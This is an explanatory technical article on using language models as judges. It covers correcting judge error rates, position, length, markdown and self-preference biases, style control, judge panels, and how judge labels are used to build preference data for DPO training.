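Kappa shows how often a judge errs, but not which model benefits. That requires two rates from the human-labelled sample: $a$, the share of true wins that the judge recognises as wins, and $b$, the share of true losses that it recognises as losses. If a model's true win rate is $t$, the judge will report

$$w = a\,t + (1-b)(1-t)$$

because it counts some losses as wins. Solving for the true rate gives

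$$t = \frac{w + b - 1}{a + b - 1}$$

Suppose the judge correctly labels 90% of the new model's wins and 70% of its losses, and its labels give a win rate of 60%. The true rate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 − 1), or 0.30/0.60, which is 50%. In 1,000 comparisons, the new model won 500, and the judge labelled 450 of those correctly. The judge also counted 150 of the 500 losses as wins, for a total of 600. The new model is no better than the old one, although this judge has a kappa of 0.60.

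The formula assumes that ties have been removed or split between the models, and it is sensitive to both rates. If the judge recognised only 60% of losses, the same reported 60% would mean a true win rate of 40%. Rates measured on one pair of models may therefore give a badly wrong correction for another, especially if the second pair is more closely matched. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate, and has an extension for judges whose performance varies with the kind of output.

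The correction can also be less precise than using the human labels alone. With 200 labels, split evenly between wins and losses, uncertainty about $a$ and $b$ alone gives the corrected 50% a margin of about ±9 points. Counting the wins in those 200 labels gives a margin of ±7 points. The formula is mainly useful when $a$ and $b$ come from a large earlier study that still applies. With a fresh sample from the same comparison, prediction-powered inference makes better use of the labels.

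### How many human labels a judge can save

The saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and people's. If judge verdicts are plentiful and the method gives them the best possible weight, $n$ human labels are as informative as

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels would be without the judge. In the example above, $\rho$ is about 0.61, so 200 labels do the work of 320. For evenly matched models and a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time, $\rho$ is 0.70 and 200 labels do the work of 392.

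Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in 2024 that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Developers of leading models often face this limit because they may have no stronger model to use as the judge.

The saving is even smaller for models of similar strength. At the 70% agreement that GPT-4 reached on the closest MT-Bench pairs, $\rho$ is about 0.4, and 200 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts are only as precise as 238 human labels alone. A developer who wants to compare two similar checkpoints reliably therefore needs almost as many human votes with the judge as without it.

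## Measuring and correcting the judge's biases

Human labels show how often a judge errs, but not why. To find out why, researchers change one feature of an answer, such as its place in the prompt, its length or its formatting, and check whether the verdict changes. Two studies from 2026 had five judges in common but reached quite different results. Norman and colleagues used real answers to MT-Bench questions, while Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, mostly used pairs of answers written for the study.

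| Judge | Position bias, real answers | Length bias, real answers | Length bias, padded answers | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 0.003 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | 0.004 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | 0.003 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.001 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.001 | +0.24 | +0.72 |

The figures for real answers come from Norman and colleagues' study, and the rest come from Soumik's. The scales differ. Position bias is how far the first answer's share of wins is from 50%, and length bias on real answers is a correlation. In the last two columns, +1 means the judge always preferred the longer or the markdown answer, −1 means it always preferred the other, and 0 means it had no overall preference.

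### Position

Zheng and colleagues tested for position bias using pairs of very similar answers, which make the bias easiest to see. GPT-3.5 answered each of the 80 first-turn MT-Bench questions twice, and three judges compared each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2% and Claude-v1 for 23.8%. When GPT-4 was inconsistent, it usually favoured whichever answer came first. Claude-v1's verdicts depended partly on the name "Assistant A", and its consistency rose to 56.2% when the team renamed the assistants.

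Real answers usually differ more than this, so their order has less effect on the verdict. GPT-4 was consistent on 98.8% of pairs from GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, but on only 67.5% of pairs from GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, which were closer in quality. Consistency also varied by subject, at 86% for maths and coding questions and 36% for the humanities.

Position bias varies widely by model in 2026. Norman and colleagues measured 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, meaning each position won almost exactly half the time, and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, meaning one position won about 69% of the time. Recent models can also be biased, as GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.094.

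A judge with a low position bias can still change its verdicts when the order of the answers is swapped, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020, yet its verdict changed on 18.1% of pairs after a swap. Some of those changes were probably random, since its verdicts also varied when the team repeated a comparison without swapping. The share of changed verdicts averaged 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on the harder JudgeBench pairs, but for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell from just under 4% on MT-Bench to about 2% on JudgeBench. These two judges also pick the correct answer most often on JudgeBench, so position is less likely to affect their verdicts.

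Soumik found a position bias of at most 0.04 in all five judges and concluded that the problem is now negligible, probably because models are better trained. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because it used 50 pairs of identical answers, and a judge only has to detect that the answers are identical to call a tie. Zheng and colleagues report that the 2023 judges already called a tie every time on identical answers, even though they did badly on similar ones.

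Soumik's paper also shows that the order still matters on real answers. When Soumik ran 400 MT-Bench comparisons in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties, the number of ties rose from 14 to 83 for GPT-4o and from 17 to 51 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Norman and colleagues' figures are therefore the better guide to what developers will see in practice.

Judging each pair in both orders cancels this bias in a benchmark total, but whether it improves individual verdicts depends on how common real ties are. In Soumik's tests, swapping the order raised agreement with people on MT-Bench by 0.7 to 4.7 points but lowered accuracy on LLMBar by 1.5 to 11.1 points. People had called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, so some of the extra ties produced by swapping were right. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so every tie counted as an error.

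Most of that loss comes from the scoring rule. If a judge always names a winner and a conflict between the two orders counts as half a point, its accuracy is exactly the average of its accuracy in each order. Swapping therefore requires a second call but does not reduce average accuracy.

Zheng and colleagues also tried adding three sample judgments to the prompt. This raised GPT-4's consistency on the similar answers from 65.0% to 77.5%, but made each call four times as expensive. The added examples also shifted GPT-3.5's bias from the first position to the second, so a developer who changes the prompt should measure position bias again.

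### Length

To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased items before the originals. One answer explained transcription and translation, and its padded version explained each of them twice. GPT-3.5's judgment described that padded version as "more detailed and accurate". GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%, or 2 of 23.

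Norman and colleagues measured how the difference in length between two of MT-Bench's real answers correlated with the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and they concluded that length bias has become much less of a practical concern. With 2,391 pairs, chance produces correlations of about 0.02, so none of them is distinguishable from zero.

But a correlation on real answers doesn't separate the effect of length from that of quality. If the longer answers are usually better, even an unbiased judge will show a positive correlation. If many of them are long because a weak model repeats itself, a judge that favours longer answers may show none, because their poor quality offsets its preference. The result shows that length explains very little of these judges' verdicts on these answers, but not how they would choose between equally good answers of different lengths.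 Norman and colleagues warn against assuming that the result holds for other prompts and tasks.

Soumik tried to hold quality constant by having Gemini 2.5 Flash write a short answer to each of 50 questions and then a longer version with no new facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the long ones 178. Since the content was meant to be the same, a fair judge should call a tie. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 in favour of the longer answers, which would mean choosing them 72% of the time if there were no ties. Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, and Soumik describes it as preferring concise answers. But with 50 pairs the margin of error is roughly ±0.2 to ±0.3, so Claude may have no preference.

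The test has two weaknesses. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the attempted expansion came out shorter than the original, so the longer answer wasn't the padded one. Also, 64 words is short for many questions, so some readers might reasonably prefer the fuller explanation even if it adds no facts. Soumik collected no human votes on these pairs, so part of the +0.44 may be a preference that people share.

Soumik used a second set of 25 pairs to test whether judges prefer a longer answer when the extra length is useful, cutting complete answers of about 485 words to about 182. All five judges preferred the complete answer in at least 88% of cases, so even those that favour padding can detect missing content.

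The two studies' results are compatible. Real answers differ in accuracy, relevance and completeness, and these differences usually decide the verdict. Length matters more when the answers differ in little else, as in the padded pairs. Answers from two checkpoints of the same training run are closer to the padded pairs, so the near-zero correlations give little assurance that length won't bias a comparison between them.

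### Formatting

Chat models often write in markdown, a notation that uses symbols to mark headings, bold type and lists. Soumik tested whether this formatting affects judges' verdicts, which the 2023 study of MT-Bench didn't do. Each of the 50 pairs had the same content in markdown and in plain prose, and each judge compared every pair in both orders. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored +0.10.

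This might be good judgment, since headings and lists can make an answer easier to read. Soumik and a volunteer therefore compared 30 of the pairs without knowing which version would come first. (Soumik excluded a third annotator, who had chosen the first answer every time.) The two annotators chose markdown in 57% of their 60 verdicts. On the same pairs, the judges chose it much more often:

| Judge | Chose markdown | Chose prose | Markdown's share without ties |
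|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 57% |

The last column is the fairer comparison because the annotators gave no ties. In that column, GPT-4o matches the annotators exactly, and Llama 3.3 70B looks much more biased than it does from its 73% alone.

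The human rate comes from only two annotators, one of whom designed the study. They agreed on only 53% of the pairs, and Soumik puts the margin of error on their average at ±13 points. But even a true human rate of 70% would be well below the rates for four of the judges once ties are removed, so there is probably a gap, though its size is uncertain.

The preference for markdown also depends on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for maths questions. For creative writing, Claude had no overall preference and GPT-4o favoured prose, at −0.45. Each of these results is based on ten questions. Steps and formulas benefit from layout more than a story does, so the pattern makes sense, but the annotators chose markdown far less often overall than Gemini and Claude did for maths.

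Asking the judge to analyse both answers step by step before its verdict reduced the preference for formatting from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude. A developer can remove the remaining preference by converting all answers to plain text before judging. This is a poor idea if users will see and care about the formatting, or if the prompt asks for a table.

### Style control

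Style control leaves the answers and verdicts as they are and corrects the scores afterwards. It adds terms for differences in style between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(s_A - s_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_4 z_4)\right)}$$

In Arena-Hard, the four $z$ values are the differences in length and in how densely the answers use markdown headings, bold type and lists. Each coefficient $\gamma$ measures how much the corresponding feature affects the judge. The regression estimates the coefficients together with the models' strengths, but the published score uses only the strengths. The score therefore estimates how often a model would win if its answers had the same style as the baseline's.

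For a feature with values $f_A$ and $f_B$, the difference is

$$z = \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

before a final rescaling that puts the four features on a common scale. An answer of 520 tokens compared with one of 500 gives 20/1,020, or 0.02. An answer of 40 tokens compared with one of 20 gives 20/60, or 0.33. Both pairs differ by 20 tokens, but a reader would notice it only in the second.

Suppose a model's strength is 0.2 above the baseline's, its answers are twice as long, and the coefficient for length is 1.5. Length then adds 1.5 × 0.33, or 0.5, to the 0.2, and the model wins 67% of its games. Style control removes the length term and reports the win rate the model would have without it, which is 55%.

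The regression can separate strength from length because a model's answers are relatively long on some prompts and relatively short on others. If the model wins more often on the prompts where its answers are longer, the regression attributes part of its success to length. If a model's answers were always twice as long as the baseline's, the regression couldn't separate strength from length using that model's games alone, and the estimate would depend entirely on how length affected the verdicts on other models.

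Li and colleagues tested the method by trying to raise scores through style alone. They gave Llama 3.1 70B different system instructions and ran each version on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge:

| Instruction | Average tokens | Score | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 606 | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Explain in as much detail as possible | 834 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use as much markdown as possible | 601 | 44.9 | 34.9 |
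| Be chatty | 623 | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| Never use markdown | 522 | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking for detail raised the score by nine points without style control but lowered it by 1.9 points with style control. Li and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and none of the four instructions raised any model's style-controlled score.

AlpacaEval, another benchmark in which a judge compares answers with a baseline's, introduced a similar correction before Arena-Hard did. Its length-controlled version, which Dubois and colleagues published in 2024, adjusts for length but not for markdown. It measures the difference as

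$$\tanh\left(\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function levels off, so an enormous difference counts for little more than a large one. But the formula uses the absolute difference, so 500 against 520 tokens counts the same as 20 against 40. If $\sigma$ is 200 tokens, both give 0.10.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval had a Spearman correlation of 91.9% with Chatbot Arena's English ranking, close to Arena-Hard's 93.2% without style control. Against a style-controlled ranking of votes on hard prompts, its correlation was 88.1%, compared with 98.6% for Arena-Hard with style control. The second comparison favours Arena-Hard because the human ranking came from similar prompts and used the same style features. Neither comparison shows which formula for controlling length is better, because the benchmarks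 also use different prompts.

A more basic objection to both methods is that length can be a real merit, and a regression can't distinguish a longer answer that is padded from one that is more complete. In Soumik's truncated pairs, the 485-word answer was better *because* it was longer, yet style control would treat part of its advantage as bias. The correction also helps models whose answers are too short. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rose from 23.1 to 33.2 with style control, and its answers averaged 323 tokens, compared with 423 for the baseline. Some of that increase may correct for the judge's bias toward length, but some may remove a deserved penalty for incomplete answers.

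The high correlation with human votes doesn't settle this, because the human ranking was adjusted for style too. Whether to use style control depends on what the developer wants to know. The ordinary score better estimates which model the judge prefers with style included, while the controlled score helps show whether an improvement goes beyond writing longer answers. Reporting both scores with the average answer length lets a reader see how much of a gain depends on style.

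### Self-preference

Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that LLM judges and human voters gave to six models. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The data were too limited to establish whether judges favour their own answers. A controlled test would have required rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, and the team saw no easy way to do that.

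A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with checkable answers to separate deserved preferences from biased ones. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but much of that preference reflected their better performance. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced the biased preferences.

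A judge's uncertainty can also be mistaken for self-preference. Suppose a judge answered a question incorrectly and must now compare its answer with a correct one. The question is evidently hard for it, so it may guess, and a guess favours its own answer half the time. A study that counts every verdict for the judge's own answer as self-preference will find a bias even if the judge has none. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies and found that such uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference they measured. Half of the results lost statistical significance, although some evidence of bias remained.

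Open-ended questions have no answer key to show which of a judge's preferences are deserved, so some studies use other models' verdicts as the standard. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), the combined verdict of three models agreed with people on 74% of 100 comparisons. Chance would produce about 54% agreement, given how often each side picked the stronger model, so the kappa is only about 0.43. The problem was more serious in *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), where the panel of models agreed with people 80.2% of the time overall, but only 43.8% of the time on the cases it had labelled as biased, which were supposed to prove the bias.

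In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided differences in writing style by having models choose from existing text. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each picked 20 story elements from a list of 200, and did this 30 times. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, such as originality and coherence, without being told which model had made them. The selections still differed enough between models that a simple classifier identified the source 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

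Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The team then adjusted for each judge's strictness and each model's quality, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The average self-preference fell to 0.003 points. Individual judges still varied considerably, so the low average doesn't rule out self-preference in some of them.

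The design also removes the most plausible cause of self-preference in ordinary use. Earlier research suggests that judges favour text they find easy to predict, which would include their own wording. The experiment can't detect this effect because the judges selected sentences that somebody else wrote. It shows that these judges don't, on average, favour their own choices, but they may still favour their own prose.

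Chae and colleagues then added labels to selections of similar quality. Judges gave their own selections an average of 4.92 when these were labelled as their own and 4.50 when they were labelled as another language model's. For selections that came from other models, the averages with the same two labels were 4.91 and 4.48. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, whether or not the label was true.

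The model name attached to an answer had a much clearer effect on the judge than which model actually wrote it, and the name is easy to remove. A developer should strip model names from the prompt and from the answers, since chat models sometimes introduce themselves. The judge may still prefer familiar wording, so the safest choice is a judge from a company whose models aren't in the comparison. A judge may also favour models trained on its own data, and hiding the names won't prevent that.

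### What the corrections gain and cost

Soumik compared several corrections on the same 400 MT-Bench pairs and about 200 LLMBar pairs. The rubric had the judge score five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, before naming a winner. The reasoning prompt required a step-by-step analysis first. The combined version used both and judged each pair in both orders. Averaged over the five judges, the changes in agreement with the human labels were:

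| Correction | Calls per pair | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order | 2 | +2.1 points | −6.1 points |
| Rubric | 1 | +1.0 | −1.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| Rubric, reasoning and swapping | 2 | +4.7 | −4.6 |

Reasoning gives the best balance of accuracy and compute, because it is the only correction that helped on both benchmarks and it needs only one call, though a longer one. The combined version did best on MT-Bench but lost accuracy on LLMBar, where the ties it declares when verdicts conflict always count as errors.

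The effect varied widely between judges. The combined version raised Claude Sonnet 4 from 58.0% to 69.5% on MT-Bench but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro from 66.0% to 65.5%. Claude had initially declared 98 ties, almost the same number as in the human labels, but evidently on different pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 63.5% to 71.0%, the highest result in the study, and cost about $1 per 1,000 comparisons, compared with about $15 for Claude. The gains for Claude and Flash remain statistically significant after adjusting for the study's twenty statistical comparisons, but most of the smaller gains do not. Soumik ran these judges between April and June 2025, so newer ones may respond differently.

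Higher agreement can come with more bias. With the combined version, GPT-4o's score on the padded answers rose from −0.04 to +0.28 and Llama's from +0.44 to +0.56. Scoring completeness as a separate criterion may make longer answers look better. Developers who plan to train a model on the verdicts should check for this bias, because the model can learn the judge's preference for padding.

Another option is to train the judge. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in three stages. In the stage aimed at bias, the model learned to prefer sound judgments on examples whose order, length or formatting had changed but whose meaning hadn't. Agreement with people on one test set rose from 69.6% to 76.8% over all three stages. Without the bias stage it reached 75.7%, so that stage added only about one point. After training, each judgment takes little compute,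 but the developer has to build the training data and repeat the work whenever a better base model comes out.

### Panels of judges

Combining the verdicts of several judges in a panel should reduce self-preference, because each judge's preference for its own model family affects only part of the result. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, averaged the scores of three small models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On Arena-Hard's prompts, the panel's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.778 with Chatbot Arena's ranking, compared with 0.667 for GPT-4. The panel cost a seventh to an eighth as much as GPT-4.

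That advantage means that the panel ordered only about two more pairs of models correctly, out of the 36 pairs formed by the nine models the paper lists. A question-answering test gives more direct evidence on bias. The panel's errors in estimating the models' accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

Li and colleagues found a similar benefit from combining two strong judges. GPT-4-Turbo alone ranked five OpenAI models an average of 0.6 places higher than people did and four Anthropic models 0.8 places lower. With Gemini 1.5 Pro added, the OpenAI models ranked 0.4 places lower than in the human ranking and the Anthropic models 0.4 places higher. The combined ranking had a Spearman correlation of 96.5% with the human one, compared with 93.2% for GPT-4-Turbo and 95.2% for Gemini. Switching from GPT-4-Turbo to Gemini would therefore have given most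 of the improvement in correlation without paying for two judges.

Panels help less when the judges make the same mistakes. If $n$ judges make errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+(n-1)\rho\right)$$

With independent errors, $\rho$ is 0 and the variance falls to $\sigma^2/n$. Otherwise, the panel is only as precise as a smaller number of independent judges:

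$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

However many judges the panel has, this number can't exceed $1/\rho$.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.206 among ten judges, made by giving each of five small open models two prompts. At that correlation, the ten judges carried as much information as about 3.5 independent ones, and adding more judges could never raise the figure above 4.9.

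The most accurate judges had the most similar errors. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, the results were:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
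| Six frontier and five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, yet all three erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Their majority vote took three times as many calls as a single judge and was only about one point more accurate. Adding weaker models made the errors more independent but lowered the accuracy of the vote. On 300 pairs from another data set, PKU-SafeRLHF, the large mixed panel did better, with 71.3% accuracy against 68.0% for the three models' vote, which was also below their individual average of 71%.

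Part of the correlation may come from wrong labels, since accurate judges that all reject a wrong label will appear to share an error. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely affected the correlation for the ten open judges. But those judges disagree with more than a third of the labels, and for judges that disagree with only 8%, even a few wrong labels could account for a substantial part of their shared errors.

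Using a panel of judges, like rotating them, doesn't remove the biases they share. The four judges that strongly favoured markdown in Soumik's test had an average preference of +0.64, so a panel of them would still need style control or plain-text answers.

Treating a panel's votes as independent can also make a chance difference look real. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 prompt pairs from one part of RewardBench, with ten votes on each pair. The difference was significant in 79% of the samples when the test treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52% when it used one result per pair. Averaging the panel's votes on each prompt before calculating a confidence interval avoids this error.

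## Labelling preference pairs with a judge

An LLM judge can label hundreds of thousands of preference pairs, but its biases affect the labels. Many public recipes derive from UltraFeedback, a data set released in 2023. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 grade about 256,000 answers, which gave 340,000 pairs. The largest human-labelled set in their comparison had 118,000 pairs.

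### UltraFeedback

Earlier AI-labelled sets covered narrow subjects, so the team drew 63,967 prompts from six public collections. These include 20,000 prompts from conversations ChatGPT users shared, 20,000 from two sets of model-written instructions, and questions that invite false answers.

For each prompt, the team picked four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to weak open models such as Alpaca-7B. If one family always gave the best answers, a model trained on the pairs could learn that family's style instead of what makes an answer good. The pool therefore includes models of different sizes from the same family. Llama 2's 7B and 70B chat models, for example, write in a similar style but differ in quality, so that style appears in both good and bad answers. Each model also received a randomly chosen principle, such as being truthful, to vary the answers further.

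GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty (whether the answer's confidence matches its accuracy) and helpfulness. The team scored these qualities separately because a single overall grade is more ambiguous and harder to give. Their prompt describes what each score means, which MT-Bench's does not. GPT-4 saw all four answers together so that it would hold them to the same standard, and it gave a reason for each score.

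The average of the four scores decides which answer is better, so an answer with a factual error can beat a correct one. For example, if a polished answer with an error scores 5, 3, 4 and 5, and a plain, correct one scores 4, 5, 4 and 3, the polished answer wins by 4.25 to 4.

GPT-4 was also in the pool, so it graded some of its own answers. The GPT models had the highest averages on all four qualities. They were probably the best models in the pool, but the scores can't show how much self-preference raised their averages.

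### Zephyr's pairs and a scoring error

Hugging Face used this data for DPO when training Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model released in late 2023. For each prompt, it labelled the answer with the highest overall score as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. If the scores are 9, 7, 7 and 4, the chosen answer is the 9, and the rejected answer is a 7 two-thirds of the time and the 4 one-third of the time.

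GPT-4 gave the overall score separately from the four scores above, while critiquing each answer individually. Later in 2023, the data company Argilla noticed that some answers with an overall score of 10 had very negative critiques. Many of them should have had a 1. Under Zephyr's rule, an answer wrongly given a 10 is labelled as preferred over the other three. Argilla rebuilt the pairs using the average of the four separate scores, and UltraFeedback's developers corrected the overall scores.

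### Tülu 3, OLMo 3 and LLM-jp-4

For Tülu 3, a family of open models released in 2024, the Allen Institute for AI also collected answers from a pool of models and used a judge, GPT-4o, to score them. It added answers from the model it was training. The preference data for the 8B version covers about 272,000 prompts.

For OLMo 3, a 2025 model from the same institute, the developers used preference pairs that need no judge. They took the chosen answer from a large model and the rejected one from a small model of the same family. This follows the "delta learning" hypothesis of Geng and colleagues that the difference in quality between two answers matters more than how good either is.

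Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, describe a family of open Japanese models and a stricter way of choosing pairs. The model being trained writes four answers to each prompt. The judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scores each from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest the rejected one, but only if the best score is above 6 and the gap is at least 2:

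| Scores | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 7, 4 | 5 | 9 against 4 |
| 8, 7, 7, 7 | 1 | No pair, gap too small |
| 6, 4, 3, 2 | 4 | No pair, best answer too weak |
| 9, 8, 5, 5 | 4 | 9 against each 5, so up to two pairs |

The first condition keeps the model from learning to imitate a poor answer just because the others were worse. The second removes pairs in which one point of noise could have decided the label. Safety prompts use a separate scale from 1 to 5 and require a best score above 3 and a gap of at least 1. The result was 154,561 pairs for the 8B model and 144,131 for the 32B model.

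The filter also removes prompts that the model always answers well. The 8B model produced 5,000 pairs from one collection of maths problems at its low and medium reasoning settings but only 874 at the high setting, probably because most of its answers at that setting were correct.

### Scores or direct comparisons

Four answers to a prompt form six pairs, so comparing every pair in both orders takes 12 judge calls, while scoring each answer separately takes four. For all of UltraFeedback's prompts, pairwise comparison would take about 768,000 calls and separate scoring about 256,000.

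He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, tested whether pairwise judging produces better training data. Llama 3.1 70B judged the same prompts in six ways, and the team trained an 8B version of Tülu 3 on each set of labels with DPO. Before this training, the model averaged 34.0 across five benchmarks. Four of the six results were:

| How the judge scored the answers | Average after training |
|---|---|
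| One answer at a time, short prompt | 43.5 |
| Two answers together, short prompt | 41.5 |
| Two together, with guidelines and explanations | 41.2 |
| Two together, with explanations and detailed guidelines for each task | 40.3 |

This result is surprising, because comparisons distinguished models better than single scores did on MT-Bench. He and colleagues suggest that seeing two answers at once overloads the judge. If so, a stronger judge than Llama 3.1 70B might not have the problem. Separate scores are also more practical when there are several answers, because they put all the answers on one scale, so a developer can choose which two to pair.

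UltraFeedback offers weak evidence for the opposite view. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the four-part scores, which GPT-4 gave while seeing all the answers together, and another on the overall scores, which it gave one answer at a time. The first predicted human preferences correctly 71.0% of the time and the second 69.9%. But the two sets of scores differed in both the criteria and the number of answers GPT-4 saw at once, so the result doesn't show which of these mattered. The false 10s may also have contributed to the difference, if they were still in the data.

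A developer who uses comparisons should judge each pair in both orders. If the verdicts conflict, the developer can drop the pair from the training set, whereas a benchmark has to count it, usually as a tie. Based on Norman and colleagues' swap tests, dropping these pairs would remove roughly a tenth to a sixth of the data. Judging both orders wouldn't correct for a judge's preference for longer answers or markdown, because that preference can affect the verdict in either order.

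Whether the judge should explain its scores is less clear. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline for comparing ways of making preference data. They told their judge, Qwen3 235B, to output only a number, then averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. If the judge gives 4 a probability of 60% and 5 a probability of 40%, the answer scores 4.4. When the judge reasoned first, it usually put all its probability on one number, which brought back ties between good answers. Reasoning also made labelling about fifteen times slower.

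The weighted scores ranked the preferred answer higher in 76.7% of pairs, compared with 75.4% for whole-number scores, but this comparison counts ties as failures. Whole-number scores tied in 14.7% of pairs and picked the wrong answer in about 10%, while the weighted scores never tied and were wrong in 23.3%. A developer who can discard ties might therefore prefer whole numbers, although discarding the pairs with the closest weighted scores could have a similar effect. Whole numbers also did better in He and colleagues' training test, by 1.4 points.

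### A general judge or a reward model

A reward model can be much smaller than a general-purpose judge. The best reward models also do well on tests of judging, but that hasn't made their labels better for DPO.

He et al. compared labels from Llama 3.1 70B with labels from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, then the leading reward model on RewardBench. The reward model scored 94.3 on that benchmark and Llama scored 84.0, yet training on Llama's labels gave results 1.4 points higher on average, and higher on every benchmark tested. Melikidze et al. found something similar with a newer Skywork model. It scored 0.839 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.744 for Qwen3 235B, but its labels produced much worse models in early experiments.

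Both teams started from the same 8B model and tested reward models from the same developer, so this may not hold for reward models in general. It does show that a high RewardBench score isn't enough to choose a labelling judge. A small training run with each candidate is a better test.

Licences also restrict the choice of judge. LLM-jp-4's developers label data only with models under open-source licences, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to train competing ones.

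### The model's own answers or other models'

UltraFeedback's answers come from other models, while LLM-jp-4's are on-policy, meaning the model being trained wrote them. On-policy pairs correct mistakes the model actually makes. But if all four of the model's answers are poor, training it to prefer the best one improves it little.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained three models on both kinds of answers to UltraFeedback's prompts. PairRM, a model trained to compare two answers, labelled all the pairs, so the two sets differed only in who wrote the answers. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length:

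| Model | Before DPO | Other models' answers | Its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B before its preference training | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama 3 gained three times as much from its own answers as from other models' answers, while Zephyr gained less than half as much. Zephyr's result reversed in a second round, when its own answers raised it from 20.8% to 33.3% and more of the other models' answers raised it only to 23.8%. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied answers to learn what people prefer, and benefits from its own once they are good enough. The evidence fits this, although Phi-2 hardly improved with either kind of answer.

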